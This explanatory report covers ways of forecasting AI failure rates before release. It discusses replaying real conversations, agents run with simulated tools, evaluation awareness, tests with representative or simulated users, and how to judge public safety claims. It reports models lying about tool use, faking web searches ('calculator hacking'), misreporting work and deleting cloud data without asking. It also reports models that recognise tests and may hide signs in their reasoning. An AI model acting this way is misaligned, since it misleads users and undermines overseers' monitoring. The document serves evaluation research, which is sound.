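The gap between the two methods depends on only a few cases. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any test prompt, so the prompts could not predict a change. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and challenging prompts in seven. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16.

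Replay also estimates the failure rate itself. For GPT-5.4, the median forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, and 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The table shows six of them, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
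| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replaying conversations predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. But all five forecasts that were off by more than a factor of two were too low, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

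Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts for GPT-5.4 worked about as well overall as replay. On the score the researchers had chosen in advance, replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. A company can't use this distinction before a release, because it has only the forecasts and doesn't yet know which rates will change. Eight of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight were right about whether the rate would rise or fall.

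Comparing a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one is safer than comparing it with the old model's real rate, because errors common to both replays cancel out. The forecast for harassment was 36.5 per 100,000, well below GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0. But a replay of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6, so comparing the two replays predicted almost no change. The new model's real rate was slightly higher than GPT-5.2's, at 63.4. OpenAI adopted this comparison in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), forecasting 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer harmful replies about mental health.

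### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. Nobody had been tracking this new failure, which OpenAI named "calculator hacking". The researchers later found it by running their search for new failures on a replay of GPT-5.1, so a replay before the release would have revealed it. It was the only new misbehaviour of this kind they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations, and it was fairly common, so this one success is limited evidence that the search would find rarer or subtler failures.

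Heavy users could easily have missed this failure. At GPT-5.4's rate of 35.2 per 100,000 replies, someone who received 2,000 replies had about an even chance of never encountering it.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. A perfect replay would reproduce the real rates, so any gap had to come from the replay's conditions. They then had GPT-5.4 answer messages from GPT-5.2's conversations to measure how much the change of conversations affected the results. The replay's conditions caused most of the largest errors. With perfect conditions, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from the live product's, and they have since corrected this.

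### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation came from a test, and they searched the model's written reasoning for two kinds of remark.

| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
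|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| The reasoning considers how the model is graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The separate copy identified tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it wrongly labelled as tests were mostly schoolwork or users trying out the model's abilities. An expert who gives every new model the same favourite puzzles may therefore also be seeing how it behaves when it classifies a prompt as a likely test.

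Replay with newer models has been less reassuring. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. Astra may also show more evaluation awareness in real use, so the replay didn't necessarily cause the higher rate.

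This matters because Astra also behaved better in the same replay. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a fall of 53%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had voiced awareness, the fall was about 57%, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the improvement. Unvoiced awareness still could explain it, since OpenAI found Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

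In separate tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### What old conversations can't predict

Everything before the new reply comes from a conversation with the old model. Suppose the old model talked a user out of a delusion in its third reply. The user is calm by the twentieth message, when the new model takes over and gives a sensible answer. In real use, the new model might have encouraged the delusion from the start and received a very different twentieth message.

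In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Replacing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4's changed the estimates much less than the replay's conditions did. But these two models are closely related, and the effect could be larger for a model that behaves very differently toward users than its predecessor did.

Old conversations also leave out the people who will sign up because of the new model and the uses that only the new model makes possible. Even without a new model, use changes with the school year, the news and new product features. In the median category, failure rates varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so changes in use may not have caused all of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only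 the most recent conversations.

Replaying conversations can't reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages for these experiments. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Red teams are better suited to looking for such failures.

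The check after release can't reveal the grader's mistakes either, because the same model grades both sets of replies. If it misses half of all fabricated facts in both, the forecast can match the rate measured after release even though both are half the true rate. For several kinds of deception, the grader also has to read the model's reasoning to tell a lie from an honest mistake. This will work less well if models like Astra leave signs of deception out of their reasoning.

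### Replaying agents with simulated tools

Agents are harder to replay because they read files, run programs and use online services that may have changed since the original run. If a company gave an untested agent access to live systems, the agent could delete data or leak secrets. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools by writing the result of each command the agent issues.

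Williams and colleagues developed the simulator using about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's staff. They gave it the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to online services. The simulator could run many commands on the copied code and return the real output.

To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a judge model the shared opening of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated. Without the extra material, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had adjusted the instructions to both models over eight rounds, and a human engineer might notice things that the judge missed. In the replays for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the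 judge chose the simulated ending about 42% of the time, so it did somewhat better than guessing.

Even an invented result that looks realistic can change how the agent behaves, so the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's coding runs with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones.

By replaying real conversations, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Evidence from monitoring Sol's use inside the company followed in July 2026 and showed increases similar in size to those forecast.

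The estimated rates are less stable than such comparisons, so the results are more useful for comparing two models in the same replay than for comparing figures from different replays. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the longest bar in OpenAI's July chart represented about 0.25% of coding tasks. In the September replay, Sol's rate for all kinds of serious misbehaviour together was 0.135%, but OpenAI had since expanded its list from six categories to 11, and the tasks were different.

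### Whether outsiders can use public conversations

Outside researchers without access to OpenAI's private conversations can replay public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested this method on about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write new final replies. A grading model checked these replies for 19 categories of failure, and the researchers compared the results with rates from real ChatGPT use.

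The match was loose but better than they had expected, given that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old. Ninety-five percent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the three models that Williams and colleagues also studied, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat correctly identified the better of two models about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one.

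The estimates were much worse for six categories connected with agents' work, including lying about tools and misreporting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll say that errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. They also give an average error of only 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures can't use the same measure. Larger errors in the six categories are still plausible, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

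Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Either WildChat reflects serious risks better than its everyday content suggests, or Petri's scores depend largely on everyday failures. The grader may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Nobody compared the other companies' results with their real traffic, so the accuracy figures apply only to OpenAI.

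An independent group could use such a replay to detect a large understatement of a failure rate, but not a small one. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot produces a certain failure in one reply per 100,000. If a replay of 100,000 WildChat conversations produced 100 such failures, WildChat's usual error would be too small to explain the gap. Five failures would be compatible with the claim. In practice the group should allow a wider margin, because Sheahan and Carroll ran OpenAI's models with the product's full safety systems, which outsiders may not be able to reproduce.

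For a closer check, outsiders would need the company to publish its forecasts and then measure the real rates in the same way. OpenAI included forecasts in its GPT-5.5 report, but it changed its replay software so much before it had real data that it could no longer test them fairly. It has said it will prioritize such checks in future reports.

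## Testing with people who represent the user population

Usage logs and replays both rely on past conversations, and the company holds the most useful ones. Outsiders can instead recruit people who resemble a model's users, give them a task and see how it turns out. Such a test includes the wording, omissions and misunderstandings of ordinary users. It can also show what people do with the model's answer, which rarely appears in logs.

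### The Oxford medical trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read one or two of ten descriptions of a patient at home, with problems ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each description, participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

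Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from their combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, each similar in make-up to the UK adult population. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, a chatbot that searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

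For comparison, the researchers gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same two questions directly.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with participants | Chose the right level of care when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

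On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in under 34.5%. The failure rate rose from about 5% to more than 65%. The difference was much smaller for the level of care, which the models alone got right in 56.3% of cases and people using them in under 44.2%.

People in the control group, who used their usual sources, chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users and were better at naming conditions. More than 40% of their answers included a relevant condition, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

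### Where the right answers were lost

Some of the loss occurred because participants didn't give the models the facts they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. With so few conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 34% to 72%.

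A small omission could be dangerous. Two participants described symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, including light sensitivity and a stiff neck. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to seek emergency care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" without saying how suddenly it had begun, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. A doctor would probably have asked how suddenly the pain began.

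Missing facts may not explain all of this first loss. When the researchers tested the models alone, they asked for every relevant condition. Participants could ask whatever they liked, and some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause. A model could answer that question without listing the conditions it would have named if asked for all the relevant ones.

Participants lost more right answers after the model had given them. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations on average, so at most about half of the participants who saw one included it in their answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were little better than random picks from the model's suggestions.

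The failure rate therefore depends on what counts as a failure. The models failed to mention a relevant condition in 27 to 34% of conversations, and the person ended up without identifying one in over 65%. A doctor who typed in the complete case and recognised the right suggestion would see a failure rate closer to 5%.

The participants were paid £2.25 each to act out an illness they did not have. Real patients have more reason to be careful, but they may be frightened, and they have no written description to copy. The ten scenarios mostly covered common conditions, so even 600 answers per group are weak evidence about other illnesses.

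### Whether newer models would do better

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its models are now old. More medical knowledge would have done little to improve how well they named conditions, since the models alone already did so in 95% of cases. A newer model could still help by asking for missing symptoms or making clear which of its suggestions matters most. When Potts and Sudhof reran old requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary clarifying question about half as often as the original ChatGPT. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better test scores will lead to better results for users.

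In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) responded to a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of emergencies. They object that the study made the model choose a letter from A to D and prevented it from asking questions. If they are right, an exam format can make a model look worse than it is in use, whereas in the Oxford trial direct questions made models look better than they were in use. But they tested newer models with patient-style messages, so their results don't show whether real patients would have supplied the same facts.

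*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on questions about breathing problems, also without human users. The models answered many questions well, but all three sometimes recommended too little care.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) involved real users. The study, offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app, compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that prepares people for a doctor's appointment. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared, while clinicians rated medical safety similarly high in all three groups. Feeling prepared is a different outcome from identifying an illness, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the Oxford trial.

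### Exam questions and simulated users

Recruiting people takes time, so Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted their results. They gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the share of participants who named a relevant condition. Sometimes a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of the people using it named one. The exam scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hardest.

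The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated users, played by GPT-4o. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people. They also varied too little, choosing the right level of care in either all ten attempts or none in 26 of the 30 combinations. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario had no apparent relationship to how often people did, although ten scenarios per model are too few to rule out a moderate one.

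Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* that simulated users also make customer-service agents look better. They had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 airline and shopping tasks to an agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, so a developer relying on the most favourable simulation would expect the agent to fail 22% of the time instead of 36%.

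The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulated user to behave more like a person, it resembled people less overall.

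Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it does with real people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, selected 18 shopping tasks according to how often a GPT-4o agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. On tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts, it succeeded with 30.8% of participants in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five attempts, it succeeded with only 39.0% of participants.

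Chance could explain part of the first result. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks were probably just difficult. Chance is a less likely explanation for the second result, because three successes out of five is not an extreme score. The success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

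Simulation seems more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often they fail. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four versions of a chatbot, and GPT-4o then simulated each person in the same experiment. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking, but they predicted individuals' choices poorly and raised different topics from the real participants.

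Researchers can also make simulated users difficult. In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) made simulated patients forgetful, anxious or vague while checking that they did not invent symptoms. Seven models' diagnostic accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points. A physician and a nurse rated the conversations as realistic, but that is weaker evidence than matching results from real patients. The size of the fall also depends on how forgetful or anxious the researchers make the patients.

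Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. The smaller set can also correct the failure rate estimated from simulated users. Suppose simulated users encounter failures on 22% of 1,000 tasks. When people repeat 100 of those tasks, they encounter failures on 36%, compared with 21% for simulated users on the same 100. Adding the 15-point difference to 22% gives a corrected estimate of 37%.

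This correction is worthwhile only if people and simulated users tend to encounter failures on the same tasks. If they don't, as the Oxford results on naming conditions suggest, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about nine for the 100 human results alone.

### Stratified sampling and post-stratification

A test with real people can still give misleading results if the participants don't represent the user population. Researchers who recruit through social media or a technology company's mailing list will probably get too many skilled users. They can prevent this with a stratified sample, in which they decide beforehand how many people to recruit from each group. If they have already collected the sample, they can use post-stratification, which gives more weight to groups with too few people and less to groups with too many.

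Suppose that 1,000 people test a chatbot with one conversation each. Of these testers, 70% are fluent users, who meet a failure 20% of the time. The others meet one 50% of the time. The raw failure rate is

0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 50% = 29%

If only 20% of the chatbot's users are fluent, the post-stratified rate is

0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 50% = 44%

This is the same sum as the earlier formula for R, with kinds of user in place of kinds of conversation.

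Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends mainly on the 300 less fluent testers. Each tester's weight w is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Here it is 0.20/0.70 = 0.286 for a fluent tester and 0.80/0.30 = 2.667 for a less fluent tester.

If individual results are independent and equally variable, with variance σ², the variance of the weighted average is σ² · Σw² / (Σw)². A simple average of n results has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of unweighted testers who would provide the same precision:

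effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In this example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (700 × 0.286² + 300 × 2.667²), or about 457. Reweighting has removed the bias but reduced the effective sample size by more than half.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average of the 1,000 testers | 29% | 26% to 32% |
| Post-stratified average of the same testers | 44% | 39% to 49% |
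| New stratified sample, 200 fluent and 800 others | 44% | 41% to 47% |

The raw average has the narrowest interval but differs from the true rate by 15 points. A larger sample recruited in the same way would narrow the interval further without correcting that error.

Post-stratification also assumes that the testers in each group resemble everyone else in that group. People who sign up for online research are probably more comfortable with computers than people who don't. Suppose the less fluent users who never sign up encounter failures 60% of the time and make up nearly all of the less fluent group. The true overall rate is then about 52%, and reweighting by fluency won't reveal it.

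### Choosing the population and the groups

The Oxford trial aimed to represent adults living in the UK. That population suits a health service deciding whether to recommend a chatbot to everyone. A company that wants to know how often its product fails now should instead test a sample that represents its current users or their conversations. The table continues the example, assuming that 10% of residents are fluent and that fluent users hold four times as many conversations as others.

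| What the sample represents | Fluent share | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All adult residents | 10% | 47% |
| Current users | 20% | 44% |
| Conversations | 50% | 35% |

All three rates describe the same chatbot. A report that calls its sample "representative" therefore needs to state what it represents.

The groups also have to differ in how often they meet failures. If fluency is equally common at every age, reweighting the 1,000 testers by age leaves the estimate at 29%. Researchers often use age, sex and ethnicity because a census provides the population shares. No census counts fluent chatbot users, but a company could estimate their share from its logs. An error in that estimate would have a limited effect in this example, since the failure rate would be 41% if the true fluent share were 30%.

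Evidence on which demographic groups matter is mixed. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the UK and United States to compare 28 models two at a time. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people judged how one should act in various situations, and their preferences were consistent across demographic groups. Both studies measured preferences, so neither shows which groups encounter the most failures.

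Even when participants represent the user population, their conversations may not represent real use. Petrova and colleagues let participants choose their own topics, and 71.5% of the conversations involved looking for information. When asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, participants called it a tie 65% of the time. Petrova and colleagues suggest that open conversations may not reliably reveal differences between models in these areas. People in a paid study may also be reluctant to discuss a failing marriage, so researchers may have to assign sensitive topics and then weight the results by how common those topics are in real use.

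### Groups too small to measure

A sample that matches the population contains few people from small groups. If a group makes up 2% of users, a sample of 1,000 includes about 20 of its members. A measured failure rate of 50% among them would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

Researchers can solve this by recruiting more people from small groups than their share of the population would call for, then giving each of them less weight in the overall estimate. Petrova and colleagues collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each of 22 groups and adjusted the overall results to match census data. But some groups are hard to recruit from, and Seshadri and colleagues, who wanted about 40 participants in each group, found only 22 speakers of African American English aged 55 or over.

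Another solution is partial pooling, which moves a small group's estimate towards the overall rate. A simple version is

estimate = (failures + k × overall rate) / (n + k)

where n is the number of people in the group and k sets how strongly the overall rate counts. If four of ten people meet a failure, the overall rate is 20% and k is 30, the estimate is (4 + 6)/40 = 25% instead of 40%. This protects against chance results in tiny groups. However, if the group's true rate is 40%, pooling hides much of the problem.

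Petrova and colleagues use a more elaborate version that adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics. It works less well when a problem affects only people with a particular combination of traits. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success rate rose slightly with age among speakers of standard American English, from 49.2% to 52.1%, but fell from 41.0% to 33.4% among speakers of African American English. A single adjustment for age cannot fit both trends. The evidence for the decline comes partly from the group of 22, so a larger study is needed to check it.

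### When people disagree about what counts as a failure

Even a perfect sample doesn't show which replies are failures. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), large and varied groups rated 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 60 to 70 people from the United States and India rated each of 990 conversations. In the other, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350, and the researchers removed 19 of these raters for poor work. The researchers counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater if that person answered yes to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, political content or policy violations.

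An expert in trust and safety also judged the 350 conversations, and five others checked each verdict. The expert verdict differed from that of the majority of ordinary raters in 34% of conversations. Only the expert verdict rated the conversation unsafe in 30%, and only the majority did in 4%, so the measured failure rate would be 26 percentage points higher with the expert's labels. These experts also write the company's rating rules, so they may recognise harm that others miss, or they may be applying rules that most users do not share.

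Experts disagree with each other too. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians judged chatbot conversations about teenagers' mental health. Their agreement was only 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because they differed on when a safety criterion applied.

A majority vote can hide a minority's objections. Suppose that the same 30% of raters object to 200 replies out of 1,000, and nobody objects to the rest. The failure rate is zero by majority vote, 6% if you average all the ratings, and 20% if you count a reply as a failure when at least a quarter of raters object to it. Analysts should publish the share of raters who objected to each reply so that others can apply a different rule.

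Identifying the groups behind such disagreements requires many raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), an analysis of the DICES ratings, found that ethnicity, gender and age affected judgments in combination, and that their effects also depended on the content. The 350-conversation part of DICES was designed around 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, which ended up with about eight raters each on average. Although each rater judged hundreds of conversations, eight people's opinions are weak evidence of what a group of millions thinks.

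PRISM, the study whose participants later returned for PRISM-X, measured which replies people prefer. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose their own topics but were encouraged to discuss values and controversies. They rated replies from up to four models to their opening message, then continued with the model they had rated highest. The UK and US samples of 300 people each were meant to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but some differences remained.

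The ranking of models depended on who took part. One model was seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another was seven places higher among those in Africa. Even random groups of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings. In the US sample, no model's reply had more than a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among those shown.

The researchers also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone in the US sample. When all 100 were white, average satisfaction across the sample was at least as high as with a representative group of 100, but non-white people were worse off. The models date from 2023 and a low rating is not necessarily a failure, so PRISM is more useful for deciding whom to ask than for estimating a current failure rate.

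### Comparing the four kinds of evidence

Studies of the same subject can make up for each other's limitations by using different methods. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) graded 15,555 real conversations from four countries in the Global South, in which people raised their own health concerns. The Oxford trial used invented symptoms but recorded what people decided afterwards.

| Evidence | What it estimates | Main bias | Cost | Who can run it |
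|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Whether a failure can happen, and how | Testers choose unusually difficult cases | Under an hour per crowd worker, much more for specialists | Anyone with access to the model |
| Usage logs | The failure rate in past use | Classifier errors, and harm that leaves no trace in the conversation | Cheap automatic labelling, expensive human checks | The company, outsiders it admits, or anyone using public logs |
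| Replay | A new model's failure rate before release | Old conversations and differences from the live product | Computing and grading for many thousands of replies | The company, or outsiders using public conversations with less accuracy |
| Representative testers | The failure rate on chosen tasks, including what people do with the answers | Artificial tasks and paid volunteers | Pay for every participant, plus recruitment and grading | Anyone who can pay and recruit participants |

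The Oxford trial cost about £2,900 in participants' pay, or roughly £1.20 for each of its 2,400 answers. That is cheap for measuring a failure that affects a third of conversations. In the invented three-topic example, however, the severe failure occurs once in 1,540 conversations. Researchers would need about 154,000 conversations to observe 100 such cases, which would cost around £190,000 at the same rate of pay.

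## Judging public claims about how safe a model is

Most people never see usage logs or replay results. They hear that a model is safe or dangerous from someone who has used it, studied it, built it or been harmed by it. Each person knows about only some cases and makes only some of those public, so a true claim can still give a poor idea of how often the model fails in deployment.

### Whose experience reaches the public

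| Who makes the claim | Cases they know about | Cases they tend to make public |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Their own technical work and tests, sometimes on unreleased models | What the company allows, or what worries them enough to tell a reporter |
| Researchers | Public conversations and their own tests, often of older models | Clear or surprising results |
| Heavy users with large followings | Their own projects, usually on paid products | Impressive results and odd failures |
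| Journalists | Their own use, tips and court documents | Stories with a surprise or an identifiable victim |
| People who came to harm | Their own conversations | Harm they noticed and blame on the model |
| Companies | Most use of their own products | Figures they choose to release |

These groups overlap. Axios' *America's next class war* reported Anthropic's finding that experienced Claude users succeed more often, and said it matched the writers' own experience. One of them first used AI models like a search engine and now builds prototypes with them. A journalist with that history can explain well what a model can do, but may know little about how it answers someone with a frightening symptom.

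People who were harmed are the best source on what the harm was like, but those who speak publicly are few and unusual. Surveys can reach some of the others. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a US poll from May 2026 in which 22% of chatbot users said they had felt manipulated. That is far higher than any rate a company has published, but it covers each person's whole history of use. If each user had held 500 conversations and the incidents were independent, 22% of users would correspond to about one conversation in 2,000. Users may also feel manipulated when they haven't been, or not notice when they have.

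### Why viral failures make models look worse

Suppose ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each have one conversation a week, and one in 100,000 of those conversations produces an answer absurd enough to share. That makes 12,000 absurd answers a week. If 1% of the users who get one post it, 120 appear online each week, and the funniest few spread widely.

Suppose a new model fails a tenth as often. Users would still post about 12 absurd answers a week, enough for a new one to spread every day, so someone who follows AI on social media might notice no improvement. The number of viral failures is nearly useless as a measure of the failure rate because it depends mostly on how many people use the model and how much attention the public has. Screenshots also keep circulating after the company has replaced the model.

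Viral failures make models look worse at simple tasks than they are. But a post spreads only if strangers can see at a glance that the answer is wrong. A plausible but incorrect dose of medicine isn't funny, and most readers wouldn't recognise the mistake. So the same person could overestimate how often a chatbot miscounts letters and underestimate how often it gives bad medical advice.

### Judging AI by a weak product

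In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who formerly worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, wrote on X about "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". According to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, he argued that many people base their view of AI on a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. Karpathy said he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to groups of agents.

The large differences between products support his argument. In Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 failed about four times as often when it answered directly as when it reasoned first, so someone who tried only direct answers would misjudge what the model can do.

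People who give up on a product after a bad first session can also keep overestimating how often it fails, because they stop collecting evidence about it. Suppose that 1,000 people try a chatbot that fails in 10% of sessions. The 100 whose first session fails leave, believing that it fails half the time. The other 900 carry on, and their later sessions correct any early optimism until they learn the true rate. The average belief in the whole group is then 14%.

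But Karpathy's argument is about what the best products can do, while a failure rate in deployment measures what people get. If most users are on a free plan, their complaints about it are good evidence of what most users get. It would be wrong to dismiss those complaints because a paid model would have answered correctly, or to conclude from them that no current model can do the task.

### What surveys of experts and the public show

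In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff for *The AI expectations gap* (2026) and found that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. If bad first sessions and weak products had shaped most people's views, the public should have thought much less of AI than the staff did. The survey put mostly the same questions to both groups, including when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The researchers work for Anthropic or, in some cases, advise or work with it. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives more detail.

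They differed much more about the future and about their own work.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The agreement about current abilities is evidence against a general version of Karpathy's argument, though the survey method may exaggerate that agreement. Between 12% and 21% of adults in the public survey answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis excluded those answers. If 20% of the sample answered "don't know" and 60% of the rest said that AI could already do a task, only 48% of everyone asked would have said so. The excluded respondents may include many who had barely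 tried AI. The survey also used an opt-in online panel, so it missed adults who don't use the internet.

The last row of the table fits Karpathy's argument better. Staff may save more time because they have stronger models, more practice or more suitable work, and the survey can't separate these explanations. People also misjudge time savings, as METR's trial with software developers found.

Experience seems to matter less among people who already use the same product. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that Claude users' expectations about the pace of progress were "strikingly consistent" regardless of experience. But they had all chosen to use Claude, so the survey couldn't detect a gap between them and people who had given up on AI.

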